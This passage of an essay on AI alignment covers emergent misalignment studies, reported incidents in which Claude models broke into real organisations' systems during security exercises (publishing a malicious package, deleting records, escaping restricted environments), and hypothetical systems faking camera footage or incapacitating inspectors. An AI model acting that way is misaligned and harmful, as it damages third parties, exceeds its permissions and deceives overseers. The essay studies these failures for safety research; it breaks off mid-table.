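The health experiment is close to the evidence a defender of training by example would want. If training a model to be honest about medical studies makes it more honest about code, then training an assistant to be honest about tariffs could plausibly make it more honest about meters. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that many of the tests may draw on the same underlying tendency as the training, which they regard as part of their hypothesis.

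All the tests concern unlabelled options, since lying and cheating are familiar forms of misconduct. They provide weaker evidence about options that go wrong for a reason the traits don't cover, such as a million homes heating up at once, and no direct evidence about unconceived options.

### Bad lessons also spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and later experiments have produced it with other narrow subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

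*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that is broad but varies from question to question. As with the cheeses, the effect also depends on the apparent motive for the behaviour in the training examples. When researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

One explanation is that a language model has already learned to imitate many characters, and that bad examples make it act like a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by looking for a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad training. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

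Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open and cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, a distinction Google DeepMind also had to make.

Emergent misalignment is evidence that narrow training examples can greatly change a model's conduct in other areas, though not always as the developers intended. Someone judging the home assistant should therefore ask about faults in its training on other subjects, even if its examples about energy bills are excellent.

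Good training may offer some protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. On general questions about its goals and conduct, the one with trait training lost 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other lost 0.46. But the other model hadn't been through the reward stage, so the difference may come from reward training in general rather than trait training in particular. These experiments, too, concern unlabelled options.

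### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The experiments above rely on someone being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a model learns from a less capable supervisor. To simulate people supervising a superhuman system, they fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, including mistaken ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2.

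They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

share recovered = (strong model taught by weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the three scores are 75%, 60% and 90%, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or one half. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but much less when predicting which chat answers people prefer. So a model can learn a better rule than its supervisor's examples express, though not reliably.

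This experiment is closer than the others to the case of incomprehensible options, where labellers would often be wrong. The link is indirect because the researchers had correct answers to measure against, while nobody has correct answers for the web of energy contracts.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem remains. Much published training works in the other direction, using a stronger model to help train a weaker one. Google DeepMind, for instance, used the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro to write examples for Gemini 3 Flash. The developer of the strongest model can't do this because it has no stronger model to use.

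### When skill brought real harm within reach

In 2026, several models accidentally got a real opportunity to do harm. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

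In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
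- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried repeatedly to give up. When the exercise didn't let it, it broke into someone else's system.

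Skill made these options available. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a less capable model would probably have failed harmlessly.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It later found biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm) in the models themselves. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

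Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to identify it as real. When researchers replayed the run with stronger signs of reality, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that the company was real but assuming that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator did. A lesson can carry over and still not help if the model doesn't notice that it applies. Opus 4.7 evidently gave weight to permission, but in replays only 1.5% of its passages of reasoning questioned whether it had any.

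Anthropic could not find a single cause. It suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. This resembles the case of the assistant whose meter always worked. If that assumption rarely causes harm in training, models learn little about the harm it can cause when it is wrong.

Targeted examples helped. Anthropic had early training tasks that rewarded a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but left them out of the training for the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

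Human criminals have long done similar things, so the break-ins were unlabelled options rather than unconceived ones. But Anthropic had overlooked the setting, an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It had never tested such an exercise, though people could have staged one if they had thought of it.

The behaviour also appeared outside the faulty set-up, in a separate test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos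 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### How many clean trials are enough

The rule that n clean cases leave a possible rate of up to about 3/n works for misconduct as well as for unlisted plans. It comes from the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a model misbehaves with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so:

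n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the home assistant behaves honestly in 2,995 independent cases about tariffs, its developers can be fairly confident that it cheats in fewer than 0.1% of such cases. They can't apply that figure to cases about meters, because the calculation is valid only if future cases come from the same pool as the tests. Rewording one tariff case 2,995 times wouldn't support the figure either, because those runs would not be independent samples of tariff cases.

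Anthropic's simulations of the incidents show that misbehavior rates can differ widely between two kinds of case. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise with no permitted solution: severely harmful act | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Other technical task that requires leaving a restricted environment: attempted escape | 59% | 15% | 0% |
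| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who saw only the bottom row might have trusted Mythos 5. More runs of that scenario would have tightened the bound but not revealed the 82%. The absolute figures are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In the security exercise, the two newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

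A tester can do better by counting kinds of option instead of runs. If developers leave 59 kinds out of training and the model handles all of them well, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 5% of kinds. This requires enough runs of each kind to detect a failure, and later kinds must come from the same pool as the 59.

Unconceived options don't meet that last condition, because people can't choose a kind of option they haven't thought of. As a partial substitute, a separate team can invent tricks and keep them secret from the people who train the model. The tricks would be new to the trainers, though not to everyone.

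### Options that nobody can safely offer as a test

For the most dangerous options, a single failed trial could be a catastrophe. Nobody can give a system a real chance to seize a country's power grid to see whether it declines. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test on safe cases, then rely on the system to reject options that were too dangerous to include. If it accepts one, they may not get a chance to correct it.

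Developers can't simulate every situation convincingly. Carlsmith mentions a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. Developers could tell a system that this had happened, but they couldn't produce the factors, and the system could ask for them and check any answer by multiplying. Fewer tests are also safe to run on more capable systems. For example, a highly manipulative system might be dangerous even to talk to.

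Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although his friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt. A system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous options it meets, not on every conceivable one. Behaving well on the first set is evidence about how it will behave on the next, but it still faces each new set for the first time.

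The comparison with a friend is limited because people have thousands of years of experience with how friends behave when they have the power to hurt each other, and no similar experience with AI systems. Carlsmith answers that developers could gain this experience much faster with AI systems by running huge numbers of safe tests, changing one feature at a time, and seeing how each kind of training changes behavior.

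When developers add simulated tools, money and permissions a few at a time, they can also predict how the system will behave before each addition and then check. If a method predicted correctly across many of these safe steps, developers would have some reason to trust its prediction about a dangerous step they can't rehearse, but frequent failures would be a reason not to take that step.

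## Making a system notice a new option and act with caution

No test can show how a system will treat an option that nobody has thought of. But a system can detect that an option is unfamiliar even if it can't judge whether the option is right. It can then avoid the option, ask someone about it, or wait until people have labelled it. For example, the home assistant might be unable to judge how bad a false meter reading is, but still detect that the situation is unfamiliar because every meter in its training worked properly.

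### Planning for the worst reading of the instructions

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so her reward function (the formula that scores its routes) covers only those. Then the robot comes across lava. It has no sensible score for lava, so it may drive in.

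The proposed remedy is to treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. She chose it because it led to good driving in the places she had in mind. A function that also penalised lava would have led to the same driving there, so her choice reveals nothing about lava. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the reward function and the environment Alice wrote it for.
2. Work out what she might really want. A candidate is probable if her function would have been a good way to get it in that environment.
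3. Draw a sample of candidates, score each route under all of them, and take the route whose lowest score is highest.

In the experiments, the target was worth +1, each dirt cell +0.1 and each grass cell −0.2. Suppose that on an invented map the short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, while the detour crosses four dirt cells and three grass cells. The sample contains five candidates that differ only in the value of lava.

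| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| +2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| **Lowest** | −0.6 | 0.8 |

A robot that takes Alice's function literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty but averages over the possible values does the same, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Only a robot that follows the worst-case rule takes the detour. An assistant that followed this rule would also reject the meter trick, because the trick's score could be anywhere from −60 to 45, depending on a weight that the training examples never fixed.

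In simulations where the robot could directly sense each kind of terrain, the method reliably avoided lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then replaced the terrain sensor with 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a function of those measurements. Both the literal and the cautious robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to find a reward that fitted the routes planned on the sorted map and work out how uncertain to be about it, which was harder because the sorting had complicated the link between the reward and the raw measurements.

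Caution can also make a system miss good options. The robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, for the same reason that it avoids lava. In the heating table, an assistant that refuses all new options switches to the cheaper tariff, which is worth 18 to the people affected. A new option is worth 27 if it is early heating and −60 if it is the meter trick. If the assistant can't tell which kind it has found, refusing is better on average when the chance of a bad one is above about 10%. If the chance is only 2%, always refusing would lose most of the benefit of having a more inventive assistant.

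The worst case also depends on what the designers count as zero. If the robot's starting position counts as zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using typical behaviour in training as zero, but they expect the best choice to vary between situations. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to compute a cautious plan, such as taking the worst case for each position or for the whole route. Designers who want a cautious system therefore have to choose both a zero point and a way to compute the plan.

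Applying this method to a language model is harder. It needs a list of candidate reward functions that includes something close to what people want, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that it also assumes we know how the system would behave under any reward function the designer might have written. Developers can approximate the spread of candidates by training several reward models on the same examples and using the lowest score. But if none of the models' scores initially depend on whether meter readings are false, and no example changes that, all the models will make the same mistake.

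### An agent that respects precedent

Alice's robot is unsure what she values. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that is pessimistic about how the world works. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts what follows from any action and how much reward it brings, and gives more weight to those that fit its experience. It then works as follows:

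1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined weight passes a threshold β, such as 95%.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models.
3. Let a mentor choose the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if the worst case is zero whatever the agent does.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If the agent's world-models are rich enough to describe such an event, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

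(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. That model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so no earlier experience can tell them apart. The twin's weight relative to the true model is c. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, so the worst-case reward for causing the event is always zero. A similar twin is the reason an imitator of human behaviour can fail in unprecedented situations, but this one makes the agent safer.

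The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, β must be at least 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. At a β of 95%, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains weight. If w rises to 50%, a β of 99.9995% is enough.

This is the closest thing to a guarantee about options nobody has thought of, because nobody has to describe the disaster or even recognise it when it happens. The agent relies on the mentor's own conduct, which may be easier to trust than the mentor's ability to spot a dangerous plan. But the theorem applies equally to good events, so an agent this pessimistic would probably never be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

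The agent can still outdo its mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward. But nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of world-models. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will keep some of its safety, though they also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

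### Asking for help

An assistant that finds the option of early heating could ask the family about it instead of giving it up. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for handing over a decision when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. This is better than asking whenever uncertainty is high, because the person may be just as uncertain. Suppose a mistake would cost €200, the assistant has a 20% chance of making it, an energy adviser has a 5% chance, and a call costs €15. The expected loss is €40 without the call and €25 with it, including the price of the call, so the assistant should call. It should call before taking any step it can't undo, since help is worth less afterwards.

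The assistant can only apply this rule if it can estimate its own chance of error, which is hard with a new option. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces that estimate with a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. The agent faces T situations in turn, each described by n numbers, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor which action to take. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, and each action has some probability of avoiding one. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 0.7% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 5,000 steps, so a high average chance of safety per step is not enough.

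The central assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Suppose the agent is in situation x and takes the action that the mentor recommended in situation x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most L × (distance between x and x′) lower than if it had taken the mentor's action for x. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, that chance is at most 0.002 lower.

This assumption isn't sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even with a perfect mentor. In that worst case, the possible situations fall into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. An agent that seldom asks will have no advice about most regions and must guess.

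They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The agent then follows this procedure:

1. Ask the mentor at random from time to time, and use the answers to learn a policy.
2. In each new situation, see which action the learned policy recommends.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
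4. If even that one is too different, ask. Otherwise, act.

The learned policy rarely makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding disaster to earning reward. In one example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). Without help, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo the result. An agent that can ask a mentor for help can earn nearly as much as the mentor does, without anyone resetting the world after a mistake.

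The number of queries grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 theorem and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 theorem. The table converts these into the share of steps on which the agent makes a query. It leaves out constants and other factors, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't predict real workloads.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | 2024 theorem, 1 million steps | 2025 theorem, 1 million steps | 2025 theorem, 1 billion steps |
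|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers, halving the share of queries takes about four million times as many steps. These are upper limits, and an agent whose situations are mostly alike should need much less help. But an agent that keeps finding new kinds of option is closer to those limits.

The assumption about similar situations is the weakest part of the argument for new options. Plaut and colleagues discuss X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they say, a good description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This reply is reasonable, and their agent doesn't need the full description, only a way to measure how familiar a situation is. But that measure has to reflect whatever makes a situation dangerous. If it compares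 only valve movements, the meter trick will seem very close to ordinary radiator control.

Plaut concedes that a misaligned system might also hide its uncertainty, and presents asking for help as part of training for alignment rather than a way to catch a system that is already misaligned. A system trained to be unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it learn what that objective is.

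### Whether present systems stop or ask

Tests of these ideas give mixed results. Plaut and colleagues returned to CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall, but this time the agent could hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Two sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking for help at random. One of the best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that an agent stuck for a long time usually got help. This worked only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and if the wall had been deadly, help would often have come too late.

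Plaut suspects the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a different place is a much subtler change than those they usually detect. The result is discouraging because the game is simple and the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

In a study of 15 language models, Plaut and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to its chosen answer on a multiple-choice test helped predict whether the answer was right, and more so in more capable models. But in models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a probability of 90% didn't mean that the model was right nine times in ten. A developer who wants a model to ask for guidance when its probability for an answer falls below some threshold therefore has to find that threshold by experiment.

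Letting models quit a task also helps. In another experiment, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools, and an automated judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they had to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, or lacked the knowledge to judge them, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that a general reminder about safety might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

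Models find it much harder to decide when to ask. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites a benchmark called HiL-Bench, in which frontier models passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out for themselves when to ask for help. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites another test in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. It also notes that such tests usually cover only what an agent does before it starts work. New options are more likely to turn up halfway through a task, when the agent has already committed to finishing.

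The way developers score agents is one likely reason that agents press on when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* describes an argument by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that agents learn to do this if developers give credit only for completed tasks. The two researchers propose a checkpoint that blocks an action when the instructions are unclear, the agent hasn't verified something important, or it lacks authority. The surrounding software also has to let an agent stop, which it didn't in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

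All these tests involve missing information or familiar risks. An agent that overlooks a missing detail seems unlikely to notice a subtle new kind of option, but nobody has measured this directly.

### Widening the option set in steps

People can also control how fast a system gains new options. They give it a few more tools or permissions, let it propose plans in a simulation, label the new plans, and train it on those labels. They then test it again before expanding its tools or permissions further. This lets them find and label options they had not thought of before the system can act on them.

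Liaw and Plaut proved a mathematical guarantee for a procedure that works on the same principle. Their agent has no mentor but can always fall back on a safe action worth 0. It first tries its learned policy in situations close to its training, then gradually in less familiar ones, avoiding areas where the results were bad. Over time, its average reward approaches the best possible. The proof requires that rewards never drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that the mix of situations doesn't change over time. A system whose own discoveries keep changing the situations it faces doesn't meet the second condition.

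A commenter on Byrnes's post *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that if capability grows gradually, with each model only 10% more capable than the last, methods that worked on one model will probably work on the next, and developers can fill any gaps they find along the way. The commenter cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of accuracy. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computation, so progress from hardware alone should be slow.

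The commenter accepts that better algorithms, or AI systems that improve themselves, could weaken this argument. The sudden wave of AI results in mathematics in 2026 also counts against it, because a steady rise in general ability can evidently open up many options in one field at once.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that small steps between models would not limit how far a single AI system could widen its own option set. At present, he says, people take part in nearly every step of discovery, so when a person and a model find something new together, the person can think about it and say what they want. He expects this to end once systems can run the whole three-part loop of discovery without help. A system could then greatly widen its options without its developers releasing a new model, much as people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons even though human brains have barely changed in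 100,000 years.

People can keep reviewing AI assistants' plans, but this takes money and time. If a company's assistants produce 100 new plans a day and each takes half an hour to review, the company needs about six full-time reviewers. The delay may matter more than the wages. A discovery that takes 20 rounds, each building on the last, would take 20 days if every round waited a day for review, while a rival that skipped the reviews might finish in an afternoon.

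Developers can reduce this drawback by reviewing actions instead of ideas. They can let a system think freely while gradually expanding what it is allowed to do. This works well in mathematics, where a system can prove thousands of intermediate results without affecting anything outside its computer. It works less well for jobs that consist of taking actions, such as Byrnes's example of an AI chief executive, which has to keep working out what to do in areas nobody could have listed beforehand. Byrnes has doubts about supervision during use, but he considers it more promising than testing beforehand.

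### New options that look familiar

Each of these procedures depends on someone or something noticing that an option is new, and a recombination is easy to miss. A novelty detector that checks one household at a time will find nothing unusual when a million assistants each heat a home before the price peak. The classifier that labeled lava as "target" failed in a similar way, because it could only use its existing categories.

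It helps to check predicted effects as well as actions. A detector that compares the expected meter reading with the heat actually used could flag the valve trick, and one that predicts the load on the whole grid could flag the million homes. But people have to decide which effects to predict, and the further a system's plans go beyond what they have considered, the more likely they are to have left out the effect that matters.

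A very capable system also poses the opposite problem, because it constantly encounters something new. Suppose assistants make 10,000 plans a day, and a detector catches 95% of the new ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Share of plans that are new | Alarms a day | Alarms that are correct | New plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 590 | 16% | 5 |
| 30% | 3,200 | 89% | 150 |

In the first row, reviewers who find that five in six alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. In the second, most alarms are correct, but reviewing them at half an hour each would take 200 people working full time. A less sensitive detector would reduce the work but let more new plans through. Those missed plans matter more if the system searches for high scores, because that kind of search tends to find a filter's mistakes.

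Sorting new plans by their possible harm makes the workload more manageable. A plan that people can cancel the next day and that changes one household's bill by a few euros can go ahead and get its label afterwards. A plan that commits the household for ten years should wait for its label. Sorting plans this way requires a reliable estimate of the possible harm, which is available for many everyday plans but not for the several thousand linked energy contracts.

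### When doing nothing does harm

The theory usually includes a safe way to hold back. Liaw and Plaut's model assumes the fallback action is harmless, and the lava robot can stay where it is. Many real jobs have no such option. A driverless car that stops in a motorway lane because it doesn't recognise an object may cause a crash, and a system running a power grid can't cut off the supply while it waits for advice.

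Suppose the boiler develops a fault that the home assistant has never seen, on a night when it is −10 °C outside and the frail grandparent is at home. Switching the boiler off might be dangerous, and so might leaving it on. The assistant messages the family, but they are on a plane. The rule "if in doubt, do nothing" doesn't help, because it is unclear whether switching the boiler off or leaving it on counts as doing nothing.

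The people responsible for a system therefore have to choose a fallback for each job and check that it stays safe for as long as it might take to get an answer. For the boiler, that could mean shutting it down, switching on electric heaters, and calling an emergency engineer and a neighbour. If they can't find a fallback that stays safe that long, they need a person on duty who can take over in time, or they should keep the system out of that job.

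## Getting a human judgement on an option people cannot understand

Asking a mentor helps only if the mentor can tell a good option from a bad one. Even the family's lawyer and energy economist can't tell whether the web of several thousand energy contracts is a good option.

Such options are hard to discuss, because no human can give an example of something humans could never have imagined. Conitzer, a computer scientist, uses an analogy instead in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI. Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow been able to align humans with ant interests, and asks what the ants could have counted as success.

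### Seven ways to serve the ants

Conitzer tells the story through seven memoirs by humans who serve ants. He uses "aligned" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than whatever the humans think is best for the ants. He assumes that the ants can bring about each arrangement, so the only question is whether they should want it.

1. **Familiar tasks only.** The humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, they carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse.
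2. **Freedom to pursue a reward.** The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. Some anteaters eat many ants before the spears hit. If the ants understood this, they would prefer to have no humans at all, but nobody can explain to an ant what an anteater farm is.
3. **Study without new action.** The humans learn about infectious disease in their spare time and soon identify the fungus that is killing the ants. On the ants' behalf, though, they still only build bridges and kill predators.
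4. **Advice only.** The humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They manage to communicate where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection.
5. **Recognisable actions only.** The humans may act on their theories if an ant could recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal is off limits, and many colonies collapse anyway.
6. **Protected concepts.** The humans may do anything that leaves the anthill and other sacred things unchanged. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth, even if they might have liked to settle other planets in slightly different anthills.
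7. **A council that guesses.** The humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would probably like to travel near the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagree, and they can't usefully ask the ants.

An ant can't tell an anteater farm from an antifungal, because both are far outside anything it can think about. Any restriction an ant could state that rules out the farms will therefore probably rule out the antifungal too. The family has the same problem with the contracts. A rule against signing anything its advisers can't follow would keep it out of a ruinous web of contracts, but would also make it turn down a safe one that halves the bill.

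The family loses only a possible saving by following the rule. The loss would be far greater if the incomprehensible option were the only way to stop an epidemic, as it is for the ants. Conitzer grants that people might settle for one of the limited arrangements, but thinks they should then acknowledge what they are giving up.

He finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. He thinks the alignment methods that are easiest to test today are the least likely to work on a system that is to us as we are to ants. He suggests that aligning such a system may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. But computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in full, so he doesn't call the task hopeless.

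### Whether anything important lies beyond assisted understanding

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, and he considers five ways in which the ant analogy might not fit:

- **Not much further to go.** AI becomes smarter than people at everything, but with effort and help, people can still follow what matters.
- **Special abilities.** AI far outdoes people in speed, scale or engineering, but has a weaker general understanding of the world.
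- **Shallow imitation.** AI copies people well enough to be effective and dangerous without understanding much.
- **AI that builds more powerful AI.** The immediate task is to stop such a system from building a superintelligence, or to get it to decide responsibly.
- **No access to human experience.** AI understands the physical world deeply but doesn't know what it is like to be a person.

Only the first of these would make options people cannot understand unimportant. A system with special abilities in finance, for example, could produce the web of contracts and still be worse than people at many other things.

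The "not much further" view has two versions. The first is that human brains are already close to the best that minds of our kind can do. Conitzer finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently. The second is that language, culture and AI assistance let people understand ever more, even if their brains stay the same. He finds this more plausible, but it requires that nothing significant is permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As contrary evidence, he mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

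Quantum physics is weak evidence for his doubt. Engineers design lasers without an intuitive picture of the theory, and an official who has to approve a laser mainly needs to know what it does to people's eyes. So defenders of assisted understanding can make a narrower claim, that people can learn whatever bears on their decisions. But that claim could fail too. The ants couldn't understand infection, even though it mattered more to them than almost anything else.

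Even if the defenders are right in principle, that may not help in practice. Conitzer's version of their view allows for a lifetime of study, or several generations, but the terms of the energy contracts change every hour.

### Judging results instead of plans

People could judge a plan by what it achieves, without understanding how it works. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system controls the locks and machinery to protect a diamond. Many of the action sequences the system considers are too complicated for people to follow, so people look at the camera footage it predicts for each sequence and approve those in which the diamond stays on its pedestal.

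This assumes that people can recognise a good result without understanding how it came about. Often they can, as when an air conditioner cools a room. But in the vault, a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look just as good. Extra cameras make this harder, but the system might also fool them. An inspector could visit the vault, but a sufficiently capable system might incapacitate the inspector and forge the report.

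Delay causes trouble even if nobody tampers with anything. Suppose the contracts save the family €600 a year but carry a 2% chance each year of a €100,000 loss. The expected loss is €2,000 a year, so the contracts are a bad deal. But there is a 90% chance that the first five years pass without a loss, and a family judging by results would then be pleased with the contracts.

The family finds out about the failure when an independent check contradicts the footage or when the harm occurs. If the harm falls on someone they never hear from, they may never find out.

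### Letting AI systems argue before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can still check one that a debater points out. In the contracts example, one system might identify two clauses that together make the family liable for a neighbour's debts, and the lawyer could check those clauses in an afternoon.

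Debate therefore relies on the decisive point being small enough for a person to check. If the danger comes from how thousands of contracts adjust to one another, the critic may have no short passage to quote.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, each with three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which could be right or wrong.

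| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
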